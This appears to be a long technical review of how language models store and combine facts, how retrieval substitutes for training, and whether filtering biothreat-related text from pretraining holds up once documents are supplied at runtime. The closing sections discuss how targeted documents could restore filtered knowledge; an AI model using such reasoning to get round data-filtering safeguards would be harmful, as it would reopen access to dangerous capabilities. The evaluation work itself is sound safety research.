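Training methods that overcome the reversal curse may not teach a model to use a single stored fact in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied methods that hide words anywhere in a text and train the model to restore them. These methods work only if the training makes the model predict the name as well as the description. Even then, the researchers found little sign of a single stored fact. The model's internal activity looked more like two separate entries, one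 for each direction.

Putting examples in context does not always work better than fine-tuning on them. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave models pairs of numbers below 100, each pair with one of two meaningless labels. A straight line through the grid of possible pairs separated the labels. Llama 3 8B reached similar accuracy on new pairs with either method and needed about as many examples. With the examples in context, it tended to label pairs by which number was larger, and when the two labels strictly alternated, it gave every new pair the same label. These results show weaknesses in learning from context, although the task involved sorting numbers rather than combining facts.

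### Joining two facts

A person who knows that Russ is married to Hay, and that Hay was born in the town of Showing, can say where Russ's wife was born. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts like these. The training data also contained 450 worked examples of how to combine such facts. The researchers then asked the models about 243 other families. The models had learned both facts about each of these families but had never seen them combined.

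The models recalled the individual facts perfectly. They also answered most of the questions that combined those facts when they could reason in writing, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

Text passes through a model's layers once for each new token, so to answer immediately, the model must recall Hay before it reaches the layers that store her birthplace. If facts were stored at random depths, about half the pairs of facts would be in a usable order. The researchers tried to ensure the right order by training an earlier part of the network on the marriages and a later part on the birthplaces. This didn't help, and neither did training the model to represent Hay internally while it processed the question.

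The model did get some answers right when both facts appeared in the same training document, when the researchers put both in the prompt among facts about ten other families, or when only one fact came from fine-tuning. In one example of the last case, Llama learned an invented person's favourite programming language and then had to say who created that language, a fact from pretraining. It recalled over 99 per cent of the new facts and about 65 per cent of the old ones, but answered only about 20 per cent of the combined questions without first writing out any steps. That is just under a third of the roughly 65 per cent it would have answered if it had combined the facts perfectly.

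Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained a small transformer from scratch on single facts and some two-step combinations. It learned to answer new combinations, but only if the second fact had already been the second step of some combination in training. The first fact didn't need to have been a first step before.

These combinations fail because the lower and upper layers learn to do different things. For a single-fact prompt such as "Hay was born in", the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into a word. In a two-step question, the lower layers find Hay, and the upper layers then have to look up her birthplace, which they can't do if training never required it. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers directly on this task, or changed the network so that it ran the same layers twice,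 the model did substantially better on the combinations it had failed.

This suggests that pretraining on a whole subject is better than fine-tuning on a list of facts. A threshold for open tenders appears in commentaries, worked examples and court reports, usually as one step in an argument, so a model that learns it from them also gets practice in using it. A fact that appears only in isolation may stay as hard to combine with other facts as Hay's birthplace, even if the model learned it in pretraining.

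Models don't automatically combine facts in their context either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with seven short sentences. Three give birth years, three say that one person was born in the same year as another, and the last asks for a birth year that the model can find only by following such a link. Guessing scores 33.3 per cent. After pretraining on a trillion tokens, transformers with eight billion parameters scored about 50 per cent, but they lost most of that lead when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. All other models in the study scored close to the guessing rate. Much stronger models read procurement manuals today, but the test shows that models have to learn to combine facts in context during pretraining.

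### Hints scattered over thousands of documents

Sometimes training data contain many hints of a fact but never state it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) used harmless facts to study whether a model could work out a dangerous one after a developer had removed every explicit statement of it. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five hidden cities, which had labels such as "City 50337" for Paris. They used about 5,000 examples for each hidden city. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden city it was paired with, and the distances contained small random errors.

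When asked afterwards what City 50337 was, the models named the right city 56 per cent of the time on average, with no distances in the context and no written reasoning. They could also use the answer to pick the city's typical food from dishes of neighbouring countries, giving the right dish a probability of 57 per cent on average.

In another experiment, the training data consisted of single coin flips, and the researchers tested whether the model had learned how often a coin came up heads. To tell a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one at 80 per cent, with a 10 per cent chance of error either way, takes roughly

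$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.28\,\left(\sqrt{0.7\times0.3}+\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}\right)}{0.8-0.7}\right)^2\approx 121$$

flips. (Treutlein and colleagues give 122.) The probabilities that the fine-tuned models gave to the two values identified the coin correctly in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all 8 for GPT-4, though the models were often wrong about the exact figure.

Training can add up so many observations because each one leaves a trace in the same weights. In the simplest case, a single weight $\theta$ sets the predicted probability of heads, $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. After each flip, training changes it by

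$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,(x-p)$$

where $x$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and $\eta$ is a small step size. If the coin really lands heads with probability $b$, the average change is $\eta(b-p)$, which reaches zero only when $p=b$. The weight settles near the true value although no document states it and the model never sees two flips together. This explains how a model comes to predict flips well. It doesn't explain why the model can then describe the coin in words, which its training never asked for.

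Treutlein and colleagues also put the same kind of examples in GPT-3.5's context, and it did worse on every task than it did after training. But its context window held at most 200 examples, compared with up to 32,000 in training, and the researchers didn't let it reason in writing. They had also chosen the tasks to show what training can do, and GPT-4 did better with context in early trials. If an example takes about 40 tokens, all 5,000 distances for one city take about 200,000 tokens, which fits in the context windows of several current models. A model that can run a program would need far fewer distances, because a handful is enough to locate a point on the globe.

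The lasting advantage of weights is that they can capture patterns spread over more text than a context window holds, and patterns that nobody thought to look for. For example, how long tenders really take becomes clear only across hundreds of award notices. An agent could collect the dates in a table with modest effort, but only once it suspects that they matter.

Models were also unreliable at inferring facts from scattered hints. GPT-3.5 learned simple functions from examples but failed on several slightly more complex ones, and it mostly failed to identify a mixture of two functions. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that models of the time could piece together anything dangerous this way. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave both models.

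### When a document contradicts training

New knowledge can contradict old knowledge. Suppose the assistant learned in training that the threshold for open tenders was €150,000, as it used to be, but the current manual gives €200,000. Augenstein calls this a context-memory conflict, as opposed to an intra-memory conflict, in which the training data disagreed.

Earlier studies differed widely on how often models follow a document that contradicts what they learned in training. In a 2021 study, models ignored the document about 47 per cent of the time, and in a 2024 study, they followed it about 96 per cent of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to the documents. The 2021 study swapped one name in a passage whose other details still fitted the original name, while the 2024 study used fluent text written to support the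 false answer.

Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, then tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. A single false sentence preceded each question. In a second version, the user cited a new source that contradicted the model's own earlier answer in the conversation. A third version used 100 of the questions and included an instruction to the model to rely on its own knowledge.

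| Model | False sentence alone | After the model had answered | After it had answered, well-known subjects only | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

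The percentages show how often each model adopted the false answer. The models nearly always adopted it when given a document alone. They did so less often when they had already committed to an answer, especially on subjects with many Wikipedia readers, which had probably appeared often in their training data. The instruction had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models adopted the false answer every time.

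These figures overstate how readily models abandon correct answers. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62 per cent of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 52 per cent, so the false sentence often replaced an answer that was already wrong. Still, GPT-5.5 followed a single false sentence on 98.7 per cent of the questions about well-known subjects. The utility's assistant would therefore probably use the manual's new threshold, unless it had already told the engineer the old one.

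Findings conflict on which facts most resist correction. Augenstein reports that context is least persuasive on facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that these traits predict resistance better than a subject's popularity does. That would be a problem for the utility, whose manual exists to keep up with changing thresholds. Jeripity Venkata found that popularity was the only useful predictor, but he measured changeability by how often people edited a subject's Wikidata entry, and nearly all his questions were about facts that don't change.

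Deferring to the context causes problems when a task needs both the context and what the model learned in training. According to earlier research cited by Jeripity Venkata, six models abandoned their original answers in over 60 per cent of cases when given even an irrelevant passage. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between the two sources hardly affect tasks that need little knowledge but seriously harm performance on those that need a lot. An assistant working through a procurement manual might likewise fail to use what it knows about pump manufacturers, although nothing in the manual contradicts it.

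Documents in the context can also contradict each other, as when a search returns both the old manual and the new one. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 5,781 such cases, some of which took several steps of reasoning to detect. The models handled them poorly and tended to favour whichever evidence came first, even though their internal activity suggested they had detected the conflict. If the old manual comes first, the assistant may apply the old threshold.

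### From a few facts to a whole subject

Gemini 1.5 Flash combined new facts better when it read them in context than when it learned them through plain fine-tuning, and a repetition with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same result. So for a small set of new facts, runtime knowledge is not harder to integrate than knowledge from plain fine-tuning. A utility that wants its assistant to connect the rules in one manual should put the manual in the context before it considers fine-tuning.

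Pretraining on a subject differs from training on a bare list of facts because the model sees the same facts in many forms. A textbook explains the rule on related contracts, a court applies it to three purchases for one school, and a consultant warns clients about it. These texts state some facts in both directions and draw many of the conclusions that a list leaves out. Lampinen and colleagues imitated this variety on a small scale by enlarging their training data, and fine-tuning on the enlarged data often worked better than having the model read the facts in context. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues point the same way, since the model could use a fact as the second step in its reasoning only after the fact had been used that way in training.

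Pretraining doesn't fully solve the problem. Balesni and colleagues note that other researchers have found the reversal curse in models pretrained on natural text and on large amounts of synthetic text. More documents may not help if they all state a relation in the same direction.

The tests also favored learning from context, because the researchers chose a compact set of documents that contained every fact the questions needed. In practice, someone has to choose from a literature that may be thousands of times larger than the window. A model pretrained on procurement might connect the pumping station with an obscure ruling that nobody thought to supply, which a model that reads only the manual can't do, however well it combines the facts in its context. Pretraining seems likely to have the advantage here, but none of these experiments compares a model pretrained on a whole subject with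 one that can only read about it.

Some of that advantage could be available at runtime. A model with the documents in its context generated the inferences that improved fine-tuning, so the assistant could read such inferences as notes instead of learning them in training.

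## How far retrieval can replace training

A developer with a billion tokens of procurement documents can train a model on them or put them in a datastore for the model to search. Substitution is the exchange rate between these two uses: the number of pretraining tokens that one token in the datastore saves. Suppose a model has trained on $D$ tokens and searches a datastore of $R$ tokens. If a model of the same size would need $D_{\text{eff}}$ training tokens to do equally well without the datastore, the rate is

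$$\sigma=\frac{D_{\text{eff}}-D}{R}$$

If a datastore of 1 billion tokens makes a model trained on 10 billion tokens perform as well as one trained on 13 billion, each datastore token replaces three training tokens, a rate of 3. A rate below 1 means the same text would have helped more as extra training data.

Earlier research showed that retrieval helps most with rare facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that a model answers a factual question better when more documents in its training data are about it, and that retrieval weakens this dependence. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) sorted questions by the popularity of their subjects and tested systems that decide for each question whether to search. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024), Shao, He and colleagues built a datastore of 1.4 trillion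 tokens and found that performance kept rising as they enlarged it. Retrieving from it raised Llama 2 7B's score on a trivia test from 64.1 to 77.0 per cent, but added only 3.5 points on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

### One corpus for training and searching

None of these studies measured how much training a datastore of a given size can replace. Singh and colleagues measured this by training models of six sizes from scratch, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of a general web corpus. They gave the models datastores of different sizes, the largest holding 20 billion tokens. Each smaller datastore was a subset of the larger ones, so that only the amount of text changed. The datastore came from a part of the corpus that the models had not seen in the main experiments, and from their own training data in others.

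For each question, the system searched once and put the five best-matching passages in front of the question. The nine benchmarks covered common sense, reasoning, school science and general knowledge. The main measure was the probability that a model gave to the right answer, expressed as perplexity per character:

$$L=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of characters in the answer. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicts the answer with certainty, and a perplexity of 2 means its average uncertainty per character equals that of a choice between two equally likely characters.

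### The scaling law

Singh and colleagues fitted one formula to the results on each benchmark. For a model with $N$ billion parameters, $D$ billion training tokens and a datastore of $R$ billion tokens, it is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+L_0-\frac{C\,\log(1+\eta R)}{N^{\delta}\left(\frac{D}{10N}\right)^{\zeta}}$$

Three terms describe a model without retrieval. The first shrinks as the model grows, the second shrinks as the model trains on more text, and the third, $L_0$, is the perplexity that would remain with unlimited parameters and training.

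The last term is the improvement from retrieval. $C$ sets its size for a model with a billion parameters and ten training tokens per parameter. The exponent $\delta$ determines how the improvement changes with model size, and $\zeta$ how it changes with training per parameter. Both were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks, which means that small and lightly trained models gained more from retrieval on those benchmarks. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search-engine queries, $\delta$ is 0.604 and $\zeta$ is 0.258. A model a tenth of the size therefore gains about four times as much, while ten times as much training per parameter cuts the gain by about 45 per cent.

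The logarithm describes diminishing returns, since each tenfold increase in datastore size adds about the same improvement. The constant $\eta$ should show how large a datastore has to be before it starts to help, but on every benchmark the best fit set it to one million, the highest value the researchers allowed. The formula therefore can't describe very small datastores, such as a single manual.

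When the researchers tested the formula on combinations of model size and training left out of the fit, its average error was 6.3 per cent. A simpler formula, in which every model gains equally from retrieval, had an average error of 7.0 per cent. The two exponents therefore improved the predictions only slightly, though they did so on all nine benchmarks. Predictions for model sizes left out of the fit were off by 11 per cent on average, mainly because of the smallest model.

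### Exchange rates

To calculate substitution, the researchers took the perplexity $L^*$ that a model reached with retrieval and asked how much training would give the same result without it. Solving the first three terms of the law for $D$ gives, again in billions of tokens,

$$D_{\text{eff}}=\left(\frac{B}{L^*-L_0-A/N^{\alpha}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

They report the resulting rates for seven benchmarks at three levels of training.

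| Benchmark | 1 training token per parameter | 10 tokens per parameter | 100 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.23 | 2.72 | 13.6 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.38 | 27.8 | 64.4 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.06 | 9.14 | 11.2 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.20 | 11.7 | 78.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.32 | 6.05 | −10.5 |
| StrategyQA (implicit reasoning) | 7.89 | 0.95 | 105 |
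| CommonsenseQA | 678 | 1,217 | 1,951 |

When a model is trained on one token per parameter, retrieval is a poor replacement for training on most of the benchmarks. Based on a line fitted across all model sizes, retrieval becomes an efficient substitute at about 5 training tokens per parameter (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 6.4). Above that threshold, each datastore token replaces several training tokens.

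The rate rises with training mostly because additional training becomes less useful. In the law, the benefit of one more training token is proportional to $D^{-\beta-1}$, which shrinks quickly as $D$ grows, so even a constant gain from retrieval would replace more and more training tokens. This also explains the very large figures for CommonsenseQA, where doubling the training data removes only about 6 per cent of the term that depends on data, compared with 22 per cent on Natural Questions. The rate of 1,951 reflects how little further training helps on that benchmark more than how useful the datastore is.

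Individual entries are also unreliable. The negative rate for OpenBookQA probably comes from an error in the fitted curve rather than harm from retrieval, since the researchers' separate measure of improvement is positive at the same point.

Most of the benefit comes from the first part of the datastore. In the median case, one datastore token per parameter gave 91 per cent of the largest gain. Shao and colleagues saw no obvious levelling off, but a logarithmic curve can fit both results. Under the fitted law for Natural Questions, expanding the datastore 70-fold, from 20 billion tokens to 1.4 trillion, would increase the improvement by only about a quarter. That increase would still appear as a steady rise on a graph with a logarithmic scale.

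### A model with a billion parameters

For a model with a billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens, the denominator of the last term equals 1, so the improvement is $C\log(1+\eta R)$. For Natural Questions, $C$ is 0.01321. A datastore of 1 billion tokens lowers perplexity by $0.01321\times13.8\approx0.18$, and one of 20 billion lowers it by about 0.22. The first billion tokens thus provide 82 per cent of the improvement from 20 billion, slightly less than the median the researchers measured.

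If the rate of 2.72 from the table holds for this model and datastore, a billion tokens of searchable text save 2.72 billion training tokens. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the saving for a model with 1 billion parameters is $6\times10^9\times2.72\times10^9\approx1.6\times10^{19}$ operations. But the embedding model that turned the text into vectors has 8 billion parameters and takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, or $1.6\times10^{19}$ for the billion tokens. Embedding the text therefore takes almost exactly as much compute as the datastore saves in training.

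| Training tokens so far | Training tokens saved by a billion-token datastore | Operations saved | Operations to embed the datastore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.23 billion | $0.14\times10^{19}$ | $1.6\times10^{19}$ |
| 10 billion | 2.72 billion | $1.6\times10^{19}$ | $1.6\times10^{19}$ |
| 100 billion | 13.6 billion | $8.2\times10^{19}$ | $1.6\times10^{19}$ |

Embedding the query and reading the passages takes about $1.2\times10^{13}$ operations per question, so a million questions take nearly as many operations as embedding the datastore. After a million questions, further training would take less compute than retrieval for the model with 10 billion training tokens. For the model with 100 billion, retrieval would take less compute until about 5.4 million questions.

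These calculations are only illustrative. The rate depends on the datastore's size, because later tokens add less than early ones, but the published rates aren't broken down by size. A smaller embedding model would also lower the cost considerably, and several models can share one datastore.

### Better odds or better answers

Lower perplexity doesn't always mean more right answers. When Singh and colleagues fitted the same law to error rates on the six multiple-choice benchmarks, both exponents were negative on all six, meaning that larger and more heavily trained models gained more from retrieval. Perplexity showed the opposite pattern on most benchmarks. On ARC Easy, going from 10 to 100 training tokens per parameter reduces the improvement in perplexity from retrieval by about a fifth but triples the improvement in accuracy.

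The researchers traced the reversal to competition between answers. The reversal already appeared when they measured the probability of the right option relative to the others, before the model picked one. A likely explanation is that a passage on the right topic makes all related words more probable. For a question about which gas plants absorb, a passage about photosynthesis raises the probability of both "carbon dioxide" and "oxygen". A weak model may still choose the wrong one, whereas a stronger model identifies which one the passage supports.

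The problem is worse for Natural Questions and SimpleQA (a set of obscure factual questions), the two benchmarks closest to plain lookup. On both, the share of exactly right answers hardly changed from one model or datastore to another, so the researchers couldn't fit a stable law to it. The exchange rate of 2.72 therefore measures how much more probable the right answer became, and the model may still have answered most questions wrongly.

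Retrieval corrected some individual answers. A model changed its answer about when anyone was last on the moon from "200 years ago" to 1972 after the search returned a timeline of the Apollo missions. For school mathematics, the search mostly returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings, which didn't help. The researchers also tried queries that already contained the right answer, to imitate a nearly perfect search. This improved results on factual questions but barely changed results on mathematics.

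### Searching the training data again

In experiments by Singh and colleagues, retrieval helped mostly by giving models text that they had already seen in training but could not easily recall. When the datastore was filled with training data, the three largest models kept 72 to 92 per cent of the improvement in perplexity that unseen text brought. The remainder, which depends on new information, was largest for lightly trained models and generally approached zero as training increased.

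Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, found the same effect in much larger models. They trained five models on public datasets, with about 20 tokens per parameter, and let them search the same datasets during tests. To measure the gain, they fitted a curve to the MMLU scores of the models without retrieval and used it to estimate how much computation such a model would need to match each score achieved with retrieval.

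| Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU without retrieval | MMLU with retrieval | Computation needed to match it by training alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 147 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 times |
| 12.6 billion | 252 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 times |
| 23.3 billion | 503 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 times |
| 36.8 billion | 786 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 times |
| 77.8 billion | 1.57 trillion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 times |

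These figures give a rough exchange rate. If training computation is best spent at 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model would need at least 2.88 times as many training tokens, or 4.5 trillion instead of 1.57 trillion, to score as well without retrieval as it does with it. The datasets hold about 1.2 trillion tokens, so each token in them saves at least 2.5 training tokens. That is close to the rate for Natural Questions at ten tokens per parameter, although the measure here is accuracy.

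The smaller models could search text they had not trained on, which might have inflated their gains. Fang and colleagues checked this by having each model search a random sample of the datasets, as large as the text it had trained on, and MMLU scores stayed about the same. They also found 14.1 per cent of the MMLU questions in the training data. Removing every document that overlapped with a test question barely reduced the gain. On a set of mathematics problems, 32 per cent of which were in the data, the gain shrank more but remained substantial.

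The improvement in accuracy falls from 11.9 points for the smallest model to 5.5 for the largest. Singh and colleagues found that larger models gain more, but the two studies cover different ranges of models. Very weak models can't make use of a passage, and very strong ones already know many of the answers, so the gain is probably greatest somewhere in between. The results of Shao and colleagues fit this explanation. Pythia, a family of older open models, gained a lot from retrieval on simple factual questions, but its 12-billion-parameter model scored close to chance on MMLU with or without retrieval. OLMo models, which had more and better training data, did score higher on MMLU with retrieval.

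Retrieval also helped with more than recalling facts. In tests by Fang and colleagues, it was worth more training computation in science and mathematics than in the humanities. The 6.4-billion-parameter model's largest gains included 17 points in international law and 16.8 in college physics. They suggest that reading a passage may give a model additional processing as well as stored facts. Doubling the model's size changed 39.7 per cent of its answers, while retrieval changed 28.1 per cent. They take the smaller change from retrieval as a sign that models often ignore unhelpful passages.

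### Studying a document instead of reading it

Training a model on a document can work as well as having it read the document at runtime, if the developer puts enough work into each document. In Lin and colleagues' method, Active Reading, a model first proposes ways to study a document, such as making a timeline of a historical event or comparing a concept with a related one. It then uses each one to write new training text. On the obscure Wikipedia questions described earlier, this worked much better than simpler kinds of training.

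| What Llama 3.1 8B received | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Training on the articles, repeated | 16% |
| Training on paraphrases | 26% |
| Training on generated questions and answers | 48% |
| Training on text from Active Reading | 66% |
| The right article in its context | 66% |

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters answered 91 per cent of the questions correctly with the same articles in its context, so the articles contained far more than the 8-billion-parameter model could extract. On questions whose answer is just a figure or a name from company accounts, the smaller model scored 66 per cent after training and 85 per cent with the right pages in its context.

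The training text came to about 670,000 words for each of roughly 6,000 articles, while reading an article once means processing a few thousand. When the researchers added 16 times as many articles, still far short of all of Wikipedia, without changing the method, the model recalled far fewer of the original facts. A higher learning rate (larger changes to the weights at each step) and a large share of ordinary pretraining text restored its performance but required a much longer training run.

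Lin and colleagues deliberately did not compare training with a complete retrieval system. They note that modern retrieval systems reportedly score almost as well as a model given the right article, and conclude that training still lags well behind reading overall. The utility could expect a trained assistant to recall a threshold as well as a small model reads it, but not to interpret a bidder's accounts as well as a small model that has them to read.

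### Turning documents into weights at runtime

Some researchers have tried to combine the two kinds of knowledge by turning each document into a small set of additional weights, known as an adapter. When a search finds a document, the system adds its adapter to the model's weights for the duration of the question:

$$\theta'=\theta+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta\theta_i$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\Delta\theta_i$ for the adapter of the $i$-th document found. The documents no longer take up space in the model's context. The adapters change the feed-forward layers, where models seem to store most facts, so they might also help a model combine information from the documents it has found.

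Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested whether adapters carry facts. They wrote 600 questions about 300 news articles from 2025, published after their models' training data ended. To make an adapter, they had the model write one new version of a passage and three questions with answers, then trained the adapter on these once. They supplied the right passages directly, so search errors couldn't affect the results.

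| Model | No document | Adapters only | Text in context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.5% | 64.2% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.8% | 20.3% | 69.8% | 77.2% |

The adapters contained some facts, but far fewer than the text. They also did much worse on questions that require combining facts from several passages. On one such test, Qwen2.5 7B scored 32.3 per cent with the adapters alone, 67.3 per cent with the text alone and 80.7 per cent with both. The adapters were therefore a poor replacement for the text, but they improved the score when added to it.

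This extra benefit could come from practice at answering questions rather than from the documents. To test this, Tang and colleagues gave the text-only models a general adapter trained on the same kind of exercises. Combining text with document adapters still scored higher in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 47.3 per cent with the general adapter and 40.0 per cent with the document adapters, so practice accounts for at least some of the gain.

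The poor results with adapters alone don't show that weights are a bad place for facts, because one paraphrase and three questions per document is very little compared with the study text that Lin and colleagues generated. But more training for every document would remove much of the appeal of the method, which already needs a lot of storage. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, one adapter takes 6.7 megabytes, and 900 take nearly 6 gigabytes. Systems that serve many users also lose time when they have to switch adapters for every question.

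### When a whole subject is missing

The results that favour retrieval come from models whose training data already included text about the subjects of the tests. The unseen text that Singh and colleagues put in their datastores came from the same web corpus as the training data. A model that was not trained on a particular page about public tenders was probably trained on similar pages, which would have covered what a bid is and why a buyer might cancel a contract. The new page only adds details. Even the 2025 news articles described new events of a familiar kind. None of these studies shows what happens when a developer removes procurement from training altogether.

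Such a model has more to gain from a datastore, because everything in it is new to the model. In the reuse experiments, new information accounted for only 8 to 28 per cent of the gain, and that share would presumably rise if the weights held nothing on the subject. But the model would have the difficulties with searching described earlier, and it would probably also be worse at using what it found. The accuracy results suggest this, since the models with the least training benefited least from their passages.

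The exchange rate between datastore tokens and training tokens would probably be worse. In the scaling law, early training tokens improve a model more than later ones. If the same holds within a subject, a model trained on no procurement documents would gain a great deal from some training on procurement, and a datastore token would replace only a fraction of a training token. The threshold of 5 tokens per parameter can't settle this, because it counts training on all subjects together. Models below it are poor at language in general, while a model that lacks only procurement could be an excellent reader. Experiments that remove a subject from training and then supply its documents at runtime test this more directly.

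A poor exchange rate is also weaker protection than it may appear. The rate measures how many training tokens a datastore saves, but a person who wants one particular answer doesn't need to save billions of them. Which documents are in the datastore can matter much more than how many there are. In tests by Fang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B answered 69.0 per cent of the SimpleQA questions with a well-prepared copy of Wikipedia as the datastore. Adding all their other sources, more than a trillion tokens, raised this to 73.7 per cent. Adding just the pages outside Wikipedia that the benchmark's creators had cited as evidence raised it to 85.2 per cent. Someone who already knows which documents contain the missing knowledge can similarly add just those documents.

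Substitution is measured by when a model that wasn't trained on the material, but has documents containing it, catches up with a trained model that has no documents. For safety, the most important comparison is between the two models when both have the documents. The reuse experiments show that documents improve the trained model too, so omitting material from training could leave a lasting gap between the models even if the exchange rate between retrieval and training looked excellent.

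Stronger systems would probably recover more than these models did. The largest model in the scaling study had 3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of current open models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its window held only 4,096 tokens, too few for five full passages of 900 tokens. Search agents in 2026 also reorder results, try further queries and reason in writing before they answer, none of which happened in the study. However, the benefit of retrieval on MMLU fell as the models of Fang and colleagues grew, so we can't infer the exchange rates of large models from those of small ones.

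## Models trained without a subject and then given its documents

O'Brien and colleagues removed biology related to biological weapons from the training data, trained models from scratch on the rest, and then gave those models documents on the missing subject. The retrieval studies do not include this kind of experiment. To limit the danger, the researchers used what they call proxy knowledge, published research that is harmless in itself but close to what an attacker would need.

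### Filtering the training data

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, as did half of the last 50 billion. The other 25 billion came mainly from scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and instructions with answers. All the models had the same design and training settings, so differences in what they know should come from the filter.

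The filter has two stages. The first searches every document for 6,178 specialised terms, which a language model collected from research papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier scores the documents with two or more terms, and the filter discards those that score above a threshold.

The researchers used two versions of the filter. The strong filter skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more terms, about 8 per cent of the total in the main phase and 9 per cent in the final phase. The weak filter does the same in the main phase but uses the classifier in the final phase, where it discards about 5 per cent. Even with the classifier running throughout, filtering adds less than 1 per cent to the compute used for training.

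Both versions throw away a lot of harmless text. On a labelled test set, the list of terms caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant. The documents the classifier wrongly rejected included a report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

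### What the filtered models lost

O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge without documents using a public set of four-option questions on the proxy subject. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on this set, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In a second version, they calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the options together, and counted the most probable answer as its choice.

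| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy biology, options visible | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Proxy biology, options scored separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |
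| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 54.1% | 47.3% |

Guessing scores 25 per cent on the first two tests. When the model could see the options, the weak filter therefore removed about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, and the strong filter removed about two-fifths. When the model couldn't compare the options, little or none of the lead remained. Some of the lead that remained in the first test may come from skill at eliminating wrong options rather than knowledge of biology.

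The filtered models might also have scored lower because the filter removed examples of multiple-choice questions. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, which they also filtered. Both models gained about 2 points, so the gap stayed about the same.

The filter had little knowledge to remove. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size that was trained on far more text, scores 64.6 per cent on the first test, compared with 43.0 for the unfiltered model. Filtering might remove more knowledge from a better-trained model, or such a model might infer more of the missing material from the rest of its training data.

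General scores hardly changed, except on LAMBADA, where the weak filter appears to bring a 7-point improvement. That gain is probably an accident of training. According to *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the model's release page from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the unfiltered model scored 63.0 per cent on LAMBADA before the final training phase and 47.1 after it. Because the score fell by about 16 points without any filtering, the 7-point gain can't show that filtering helped.

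### The same models with the answer in front of them

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the open-book test's 1,000 four-option questions on the proxy subject, each based on the abstract of a different paper. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance. O'Brien and colleagues report that with the abstracts, the filtered models scored almost as high as the unfiltered model.

This is a small version of the experiment proposed earlier for an invented procurement code. The difference $B-D$ is small here, so leaving the subject out of training costs something when the model has the right text, but not much. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the best results may come from combining knowledge in the weights with knowledge in the context. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is at most

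$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{1000}+\frac{0.25}{1000}}\approx 0.022$$

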